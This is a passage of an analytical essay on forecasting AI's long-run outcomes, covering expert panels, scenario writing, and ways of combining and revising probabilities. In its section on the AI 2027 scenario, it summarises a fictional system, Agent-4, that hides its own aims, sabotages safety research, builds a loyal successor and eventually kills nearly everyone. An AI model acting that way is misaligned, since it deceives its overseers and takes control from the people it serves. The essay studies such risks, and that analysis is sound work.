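The panelists had not given such a probability. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each in December 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that the answers were predicted shares of votes. A panelist who expects 30% of her colleagues to choose a scenario should answer 30% whether she is fairly sure or almost certain of that share.

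Very different beliefs can lead to the same answer. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. If it happens, 80% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 4% will say so anyway. The share she expects is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%.

Ben thinks the chance is only 5%, but he considers his colleagues excitable and expects 20% of them to announce rapid progress whatever happens:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

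The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The data are still flawed, because at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had answered the simpler question by mistake, and nobody knows how many others did.

The institute asked for forecasts of a vote because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, and without an agreed answer no one could score the forecasts. All four outcomes have the same problem, since no official statistic will establish, for example, that AI dominates humanity. A vote of informed people may be the best available way to judge them. A panel could ask each member for her own probability of an outcome as well as her forecast of the vote, though only the forecast of the vote could be scored.

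The AGI question in the eighth wave is better, because it does ask for a probability, namely that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave 80%, and 2050 as the middle date *if* it happens. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about

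0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out that step. The forecast also needs a panel to do the agreeing, and the institute has planned its waves only through 2028.

### How the short-range forecasts have done

By 2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

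| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because they all followed from one surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022. A single row of the table favours the experts' view of AI by only two to four times, the ratio of their probability to the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios together, as if the results were independent, would favour it by about 65 to 1.

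The experts may also just expect technology in general to move fast. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also vastly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

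In both groups, the typical member did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the individual forecasters, and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

Epoch AI reviewed the 421 forecasts for 2025. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so rapid progress should not have surprised them. Their forecasts were close on FrontierMath, nearly right on a test of machine-learning research, too high on a test of fixing software bugs, and far too low on revenue. On computer security they forecast a score of 62%, and the best system reached 82%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

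The same people gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts' average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26,

marginally worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the score shows how much harder these forecasters found a company's decisions than most of its test results. Forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 did no better overall than those who expected them later.

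One of the 2026 panel's forecasts soon looked low. In its eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach on METR's test by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

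### Forecasts of ten years or more

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past exercises that looked at least ten years ahead to find out how accurate such forecasts usually are. He could learn little from them because the forecasters were often too vague to judge or seldom said how confident they were. Even when a forecast was precise, the facts needed to check it could be hard to find. There was also usually no simple method to compare it with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious.

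The best available evidence comes from questions that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the superforecasters, asked a few dozen people in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

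| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries become nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were more accurate than everyone else's. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat both the assumption that nothing would change and a rule that gave every country the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Most of their advantage came from distinguishing likely countries from unlikely ones. In forecasts about borders, specialists were no more accurate than others, and accuracy declined over time about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons. So forecasts for 25 years ahead can be informative, depending on the subject.

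The study was small, with only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They answered quickly on a scale with 10% steps, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success by choosing topics that change slowly, have causes experts already understood, and have a base rate of 5 to 25% over 25 years. AI fits these criteria poorly because it changes fast and because humanity has never been dominated, so domination has no base rate of its own.

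Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and found that more intelligent people forecast better in two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. But this evidence comes from questions that close soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes. Most of the dramatic events that such tournaments ask about don't happen before the question closes, so forecasters who lean towards "no change" score well year after year. Over eighty years, that habit would make their forecasts worse if something does eventually change, and the AI results from the persuasion tournament suggest that it can do so within three.

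The tournament's track records do little to show which camp is right. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on the risks up to 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither more nor less worried about AI than the rest.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is about labour-force participation in OECD countries, which is relevant to displacement. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

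## Writing scenarios and grading them

Forecasting panels produce probabilities, but they don't describe how the world would get from today to a future in which AI does most work or people have lost control. A *scenario* is a story of one path to such a future, often with dates, companies and governments in it. Some people write scenarios to predict and others to prepare. Readers need to know which kind they are reading, because a scenario can be very useful for preparing even if it never happens.

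The oil company Shell is the usual example of using scenarios to prepare. In the early 1970s its planners wrote stories in which oil-producing countries forced prices up, and asked managers what they would do. When prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had already thought about it. They had needed to believe only that the story was possible, even if unlikely, and that being unready would be expensive.

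The AI Futures Project has written scenarios for two other purposes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. In 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation. In that story the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a "verified slowdown" that spreads the change over perhaps a decade. If the slowdown never happens, that would mean governments didn't take the advice, not that the group made a bad forecast.

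### From a question to four stories

Scenario writers usually start with a decision. Suppose a government pays pensions out of payroll taxes and wants to know whether that will still work in 2045. Its planners list the forces that could matter, such as the pace of AI, the cost of robots, the number of pensioners and who owns the AI companies. Some of these are fairly predictable. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2045 is already alive, so the planners assume about the same number of pensioners in every story. From the rest, they pick the two forces that are most uncertain and matter most to the decision. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gives four stories. The planners then list *signposts* for each story, meaning early observations that would be much more likely in that story than in the others.

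For this subject, the two forces could be whether AI outdoes people at most work and whether people keep final authority.

| | People keep final authority | People lose it for good |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not outdo people at most work | Augmentation | Domination by a few people who use AI to watch and police the rest |
| AI outdoes people at most work | Displacement | Domination by AI systems or by a few people who command them |

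The story at the top right is easy to overlook because most people imagine losing control only to machines that are better than us at everything. The top left is too broad, since it also includes a world in which AI stalls and changes very little. Not everything at the bottom left is displacement, because laws could reserve many jobs for humans even if AI were better at most work.

*AI 2040* belongs at the bottom left. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in this scenario only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, while governments still control the pace of AI. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that such a world could last, since they expect people who are no longer needed to lose their influence. If they are right, a world at the bottom left would later move to the bottom right, so a planner has to date each scenario.

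Merger fits the grid as badly as it fitted the earlier table, because it leaves no clear answer to "who". If a woman with a brain implant outperforms everyone without one, it is unclear whether AI has outdone people or a person has done the work. Merged people could also appear anywhere in the table, for example as a minority that rules everyone else. A third question, whether people and AI remain separate, would make eight stories, too many for most planners to use. Leaving merger out probably does little harm in a plan for 2045, given how much brain implants still have to improve, but would be a serious omission in a plan for 2100.

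### How the team built *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. When the team reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and wrote it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a crisis might unfold, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

Until the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and the team thinks the pace could be up to about five times faster or slower than they describe. They estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to allow for AI's help. By June 2027 in the story, AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. Better algorithms normally supply about half of AI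 progress, and growth in compute, which doesn't speed up, supplies the other half, so the overall speed-up is

½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5,

or "about 5x" in the team's words. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and a superintelligence in December.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts gave some reason to take him seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a shorter scenario in which he foresaw American controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs, and models that work through a problem step by step before answering. The team admits that he also got many things wrong.

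The title caused a misunderstanding that the team later tried to correct. When they published, 2027 was their *modal* year for AGI, the single most likely one, and their medians were later. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the other 43% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the total passes 50%, and she would agree with a critic who says AGI probably won't arrive in 2027.

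### What the two endings imply about control

By autumn 2027 in the story, OpenBrain relies on a system called Agent-4. Its training rewarded success at tasks much more than honesty, and it has developed its own aims and is quietly sabotaging some of the safety research. Researchers notice, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

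In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it and becomes a trusted adviser to officials. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a peace treaty that serves their own interests, and in 2030 their joint replacement kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The team estimates that people last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. Hardly anyone in the story notices when that chance passes. The AI system still asks for permission to make major decisions and nearly always gets it, managers keep managing, and most people live well on a generous basic income. An observer in 2029 would have placed this world at the bottom left of the grid, as displacement, although it had been at the bottom right for over a year. The earlier question about shutting down AI systems would reveal the loss of control only if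 somebody ordered a shutdown.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. The later superintelligence obeys a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, and the story leaves open whether they ever give that power back. If they don't, this ending is also domination, by a few people. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

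Some readers who share the team's fears think the slowdown ending depends on too much luck. The team wrote it second, looking for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point, and does not recommend it as a plan. That is a fair reason to include it, but it means the two endings are not a forecast of the range of possible outcomes. Neither ends in lasting augmentation, so a reader who treats them as the only possibilities rules it out without an argument.

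### Grading the predictions

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes their method of writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and estimating how fast they are moving along it. A pace of 100% means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario. The group's overall estimate was about 65%.

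| Predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | October |
| A lead of three to nine months over rivals | Zero to two months |

The bug-fixing score rose 2.5 points from 72%, when the team had expected 13, so it moved at about 19% of the predicted pace. The valuation took six months from publication to reach the level the team expected in two, or 33% of the predicted pace. Revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast.

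The overall figure depends on how the grader averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which grew roughly as expected, so a plain average gives 75%. The team averaged by category to keep compute from dominating, and got 58 to 66%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model but 66% of the pace on the graph the team had published. The two percentages differ because the graph contained an error.

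The estimate of how much AI speeds up research was far behind the scenario's prediction, largely because the estimated starting point had been lowered. After the scenario was published, METR released a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, as a result, its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its mistaken estimate for the start of that year. AI's contribution may have grown about as fast as expected from a lower base, which would make the grade a little harsh.

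A pace converts directly into dates. The story's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace,

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027;

32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029.

The team then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In their Q2.5 update, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one with the poor bug-fixing result. They also called the chapter on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI companies' research into one national effort, more of a miss.

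FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast behind the story, argued from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the others expected. It stressed practical obstacles that could slow a takeoff driven by AI research. Lifland partly agreed. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the team's model gave December 2028, because he expected that the model had left things out. By November 2026, however, the group was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, close to the original story. Its dates moved later and then earlier again within two years, so multiplying the calendar by a fixed pace is a weak method for a process that is supposed to accelerate.

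A grade of 75% is good evidence for the scenario's timetable but very weak evidence for its race ending, the part that matters for forecasting domination. The predictions the team could score were about money, chips and AI skill. The race ending depends on Agent-4's hidden aims and on a committee ignoring a warning, and neither was due by either grading. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also commented that claims about whether an AI system shares its makers' aims can't be graded until something goes wrong.

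### Why detail misleads

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

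These can't both be right. An invasion followed by a suspension is only one of the ways in which relations could be suspended, so for any two events

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Each person in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The study doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. Mentioning the invasion may have made an unlikely event feel plausible, or it may have reminded people of a cause that the other group had overlooked.

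Reading *AI 2027* can have either effect. Taken literally, the story is almost certain to be wrong, because even ten independent details with an 80% chance each would all come true only

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

of the time, and it contains hundreds. The team knows this and calls it one of many possible futures. The danger is that a reader finishes it, finds every step believable, and takes that feeling as the probability that AI will take over.

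She can protect herself by writing down the bare outcome, such as "people permanently lose control to AI systems by 2035", and estimating its probability before and after she reads the story. If she gives the whole story a 10% chance, she has to give the bare outcome at least 10%, and more if she can think of any other way it could happen. If she gives the outcome only 5%, she has made the Istanbul mistake.

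Crossing out the details that the ending doesn't need also helps. In the story, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models and a memo reaches the *New York Times*, but the AI could take over without either. The takeover requires that AI automate most AI research, that the resulting systems have aims their makers don't notice or can't fix, and that people keep giving those systems more authority anyway. An argument about the probability of takeover should be about those three claims, and as with Carlsmith's steps, each claim's probability should be conditional on the earlier ones.

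The team defends this detail by saying that it made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that others can check concrete claims later. The grading supports the second point, since nobody could have calculated that progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace if the scenario had predicted only "rapid progress".

### Five futures side by side

Readers are more likely to treat a scenario as the forecast when it is the only one, even if its writers warn them not to. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote five scenarios for policymakers without trying to pick the right one.

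The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept the nine that seemed least likely to affect one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or unhelpful to policymakers, and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

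This method, called *morphological analysis*, can handle more factors than a two-by-two grid, but deciding which combinations to discard takes a lot of judgement. For example, the team ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI was already speeding up research, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations. That decision is debatable, because governments have raced to build rockets and bombs that couldn't improve themselves. The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means that the probabilities of the five published futures should add up to less than 100%.

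The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and gives each two endings. In the first scenario, Plateau, AI runs out of good training data. One of its endings, "A bright winter", is close to augmentation, with AI as an ordinary tool by 2029. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of attacks. The second scenario, Big AI, can end close to displacement, with digital workers running an economy that leaves human labour behind. It can also end with a few firms so powerful that governments can't challenge them, which would be domination if it were permanent.

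The team left job losses out of the nine questions because it considered such losses largely a result of how independently AI systems can work. Anyone forecasting displacement would have to add them back, since the same AI systems could lead to very different levels of job loss depending on law and demand.

The scenarios can still be compared with events. Coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026 in Plateau, and roughly so in *AI 2027*, so their arrival in the real world barely helps us tell which scenario is more accurate. Whether AI can complete long tasks is a better test. In Plateau, agents still lose track of long jobs, and progress has slowed further by late 2026. That doesn't fit well with METR's measurements, which show time horizons doubling every few months. Progress could still slow later, for example if companies can't keep paying for larger training runs, so the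 measurements are stronger evidence against Plateau's dates than against a plateau at some point.

The Centre says it is not predicting, but one of its main conclusions is a forecast that futures in which AI causes no disruption are unlikely. Its five scenarios can't support that forecast, because the writers chose which futures to include.

### Planning without a single date

RAND has long advised planners not to build a policy around one best guess. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes recommended looking for policies that do reasonably well across many plausible futures. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues similarly advises planning for several AGI scenarios instead of relying on a point estimate of when AGI will arrive.

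Suppose the planners in the pension example compare two ways of funding pensions in 2045 and estimate how much of the bill each would cover. The numbers are invented.

| Source of funding | If AI augments workers | If AI displaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax only | 100% | 30% |
| Payroll tax and a tax on profits | 90% | 80% |

The mixed tax is slightly worse in one future and much better in the other, so a cautious government would choose it without any forecast. If the government cares only about the average result and gives displacement a probability *p*, the payroll tax covers 100 − 70p per cent of the bill and the mixed tax covers 90 − 10p. They are equal when

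100 − 70p = 90 − 10p, so p = 1/6, or about 17%.

Two advisers who put the probability of displacement by 2045 at 30% and 60% should both recommend the mixed tax. An adviser who says 5% should recommend the payroll tax, unless she is worried about the worst case. So the planners need to know whether displacement is more or less likely than one in six, but they don't need an exact probability or a date for AGI. They can't learn this from scenarios alone. Without probabilities, they may give every scenario equal weight, and the policy would then depend on how many scenarios of each kind somebody happened to write.

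## Combining the estimates and revising them

To tell the pension planners whether displacement is more or less likely than one in six, a forecaster has to combine her estimates of what AI will be able to do and who will stay in charge, then revise the result as evidence comes in.

### A worked forecast for 2100

Suppose a forecaster asks which of the four outcomes will best describe the world on 31 December 2100. Because she asks about a single day, each possible future counts toward only one outcome, even if it passed through another earlier, so her probabilities must add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are invented.

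She gives a 70% chance that AI will outdo people at nearly all tasks by then. If it does, she gives a 75% chance that people will still have final authority. If both happen, she gives displacement 65%, augmentation 20% (laws or customers might keep work for people) and merger 15%. If people lose authority, the outcome is domination. If AI does not outdo people, she gives augmentation 85%, displacement 10% and domination by a few people 5%.

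For each outcome, she multiplies the probabilities along every path that leads to it and adds the results. Displacement and domination come to

0.70 × 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 37%;

0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 19%.

A colleague agrees with everything except the first number, which he puts at 30%.

| Outcome in 2100 | If AI has a 70% chance of outdoing people | If it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
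| Augmentation | 36% | 64% |
| Displacement | 37% | 22% |
| Merger | 8% | 3% |
| Domination | 19% | 11% |

The probability of displacement is above one in six in both columns, so a government planning for 2100 could choose the mixed tax without deciding which column is right. A plan for 2045 would need separate figures, which would probably be lower.

Surveys, benchmark trends and forecasts of compute mostly help estimate the first number. Changing that number by ten percentage points changes the probability of augmentation by seven points but the probability of domination by only two. A ten-point change in the chance that people keep authority changes the probability of domination by seven points. People worried about domination therefore learn less than they might expect from arguments about when AGI will arrive.

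The 75% also covers a long time. If AI outdoes people in 2040, a 25% chance of losing authority over the next sixty years works out at about 0.5% a year. Someone who thinks 1% a year sounds just as modest is committed to

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%.

The forecaster can also check the 25% against Carlsmith's chain. His steps after the first multiply to about 8% for a takeover by AI systems before 2070. The forecaster is therefore assuming that gradual disempowerment, rule by a few people and the thirty years after 2070 together add about 17 percentage points.

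Her tree has no branch for a stall in AI progress, so it counts a world that AI barely changed as augmentation. If 25 of the 85 points on that branch represent a stall, 7.5 points of the final forecast belong under "none of these", and augmentation falls from 36% to 28.5%. She also left out nuclear war and other disasters unrelated to AI.

### Pooling other people's forecasts

The forecaster now asks four people for the probability of domination, and they say 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 15.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5%. She can also turn each answer into odds (1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1) and take their geometric mean:

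(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 1/30.7,

which is a probability of 3.2%. The highest result is almost five times the lowest, although all three use the same four answers.

As the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues, the mean is the right choice if one of the four has a roughly correct picture of the world and she can't tell which. It also limits how far one extreme estimate can move the result. If the most sceptical of the four had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 3.2% to 0.1%. If he had said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero too.

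That sensitivity is also the main argument for the geometric mean. A reader of the post imagines nine people who know that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. Their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. In the domination example, the 50% answer accounts for more than four fifths of the arithmetic mean.

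Another problem with pooling odds is that the results for several outcomes may not add up to 100%. For the two columns of the table above, the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for augmentation, 28.8% for displacement, 5.2% for merger and 14.5% for domination, a total of 98.5%. She could scale these up to 100%, but her probability of domination would then rise slightly just because the forecast also covered the other three outcomes. Taking the mean of the probabilities avoids this.

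Pooling odds has done somewhat better than averaging probabilities. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, so weighting by recency mattered more than the choice among the three methods. But the comparison covered only resolved questions, and none of them concerned anything like AI dominating humans.

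The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. It would still be 5.5% if the most worried person's estimate rose from 50% to 99%. This makes it hard to manipulate, but it also means the median wouldn't change if that person had learned something important.

None of these rules works when the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so the two together give odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Any average would give 25%. According to the post, if both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined estimate would be 50%.

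At least one published estimate depends heavily on the rule used to combine forecasts. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates uses geometric means, arguing that ordinary means mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. This figure may describe a typical forecaster's view well, but a government deciding how much to spend needs to allow for the possibility that one of the worried forecasters is right.

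For domination, the mean seems the most defensible, because people have seen much the same evidence and disagree mostly about how the world works. But the mean depends heavily on who is asked, so the forecaster should publish the four answers along with it.

### Revising the forecast

Suppose that by 2040 labour's share of income across the G7 countries has fallen by a quarter. She can revise her forecast much as someone might after the 2026 incidents, but with four outcomes instead of two. For each outcome, she multiplies her earlier forecast by the chance of seeing such a fall if the world were heading towards that outcome, then scales the four products so that they add up to 100%. These figures are also invented.

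| Outcome in 2100 | Forecast before | Chance of the fall by 2040 | Product | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 36% | 5% | 1.8% | 6% |
| Displacement | 37% | 50% | 18.5% | 63% |
| Merger | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Domination | 19% | 40% | 7.6% | 26% |

Augmentation nearly disappears. Domination rises much less than displacement, because falling pay tells her little about who is in charge.

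The products add up to 29.5%, the probability she had implicitly given to the fall. If the fall doesn't happen, she has to revise the other way, to 49% for augmentation, 26% for displacement, 9% for merger and 16% for domination. The average of the two revised forecasts, weighted by how likely each result was, equals the original forecast.

A forecast of exactly zero can't be revised, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debates Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host (not the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), who puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Shapira asks whether a far more shocking incident than the break-in at Hugging Face could make him take doom seriously. Narayanan replies that he already expects much crazier things.

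He also gives a 5% chance that every human body will be replaced with a silicon one by 2050, which he evidently doesn't count as doom. That outcome might be a merger if the minds carry on, or the end of humanity if they don't. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "doom" means, which evidence about AI can't settle.

### Signs that would separate the outcomes

A sign is useful for revising the estimates only if it makes one outcome more likely relative to the others. Higher benchmark scores don't, since AI could keep improving under all four.

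| What to watch | Augmentation | Displacement | Merger | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in trades that use AI | Keeps up with output | Falls behind output | Keeps up for people joined to AI | Could do either |
| People who overrule AI advice | Often do better | Do worse, but can insist | Can't easily tell their view from the AI's | Find that it has no effect |
| An official order to stop a major AI system | Works | Works, at a high cost | Works on separate machines, but is hard to apply to people | Fails, or nobody dares to give it |
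| Healthy people with brain implants | Few | Few | Many millions | Could be few or many |

Stop orders are the best of these tests for domination, but governments rarely give them.

Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring AI's reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, AI's economic value, spending on compute, and abilities that matter to national security. These indicators help estimate what AI can do or how widely people use it, but none measures whether people can still overrule it, which is what domination depends on most.

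The same review suggests events that should make planners stop assuming AGI is far away. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks, which may be only one or two doublings of METR's time horizon away. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. But Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to such events, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them.

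### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can come true because people believe it. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and the semiconductor industry later built its plans around the trend. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the trend. Forecasts of early AGI could work the same way by attracting money and talent.

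A warning can make the outcome it predicts less likely. If AI companies act on Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown, forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may turn out wrong partly because people took them seriously.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of domination is 20% if companies don't slow down and 8% if they do. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is 20% when nobody has published a forecast, and three times the published figure when somebody has. Before publication, the chance of domination is

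0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 8% = 17.6%.

If the forecaster publishes that number, the chance of a slowdown rises to 53% and the chance of domination falls to 13.7%, so her forecast is wrong as soon as people believe it. She can find a figure that survives publication by solving

p = 0.20 − 0.12 × 3p,

which gives *p* = 14.7%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can often allow for people's reaction in this way and still come true.

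In practice nobody knows how strongly companies will react to a forecast, so she would do better to publish the 20% and the 8% separately. Officials could then see that a slowdown would lower the probability by 12 percentage points. If companies do slow down, a scorer can leave out the 20%, because it applied only if they didn't.

Some people suspect the motives behind the warnings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the view that calls to pace AI development come from a wish to slow the industry's enormous spending. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction. Anyone who agrees has reason to give a company's warning little weight as evidence of danger, but a slowdown would change the odds whatever its motive.

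### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard such probabilities, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. For example, a state might ban the open release of powerful AI models, which would greatly burden the people who use them. If the reason is a 10% chance of extinction, officials need to explain where the 10% came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can.

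Insurers get their probabilities from past accidents, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. Some argue that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that this would probably give a very low figure that applied only to current AI.

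A good theory can make up for a lack of cases, as it does for asteroid impacts, but there is no equivalent theory of how societies lose control of AI. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers have also used data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

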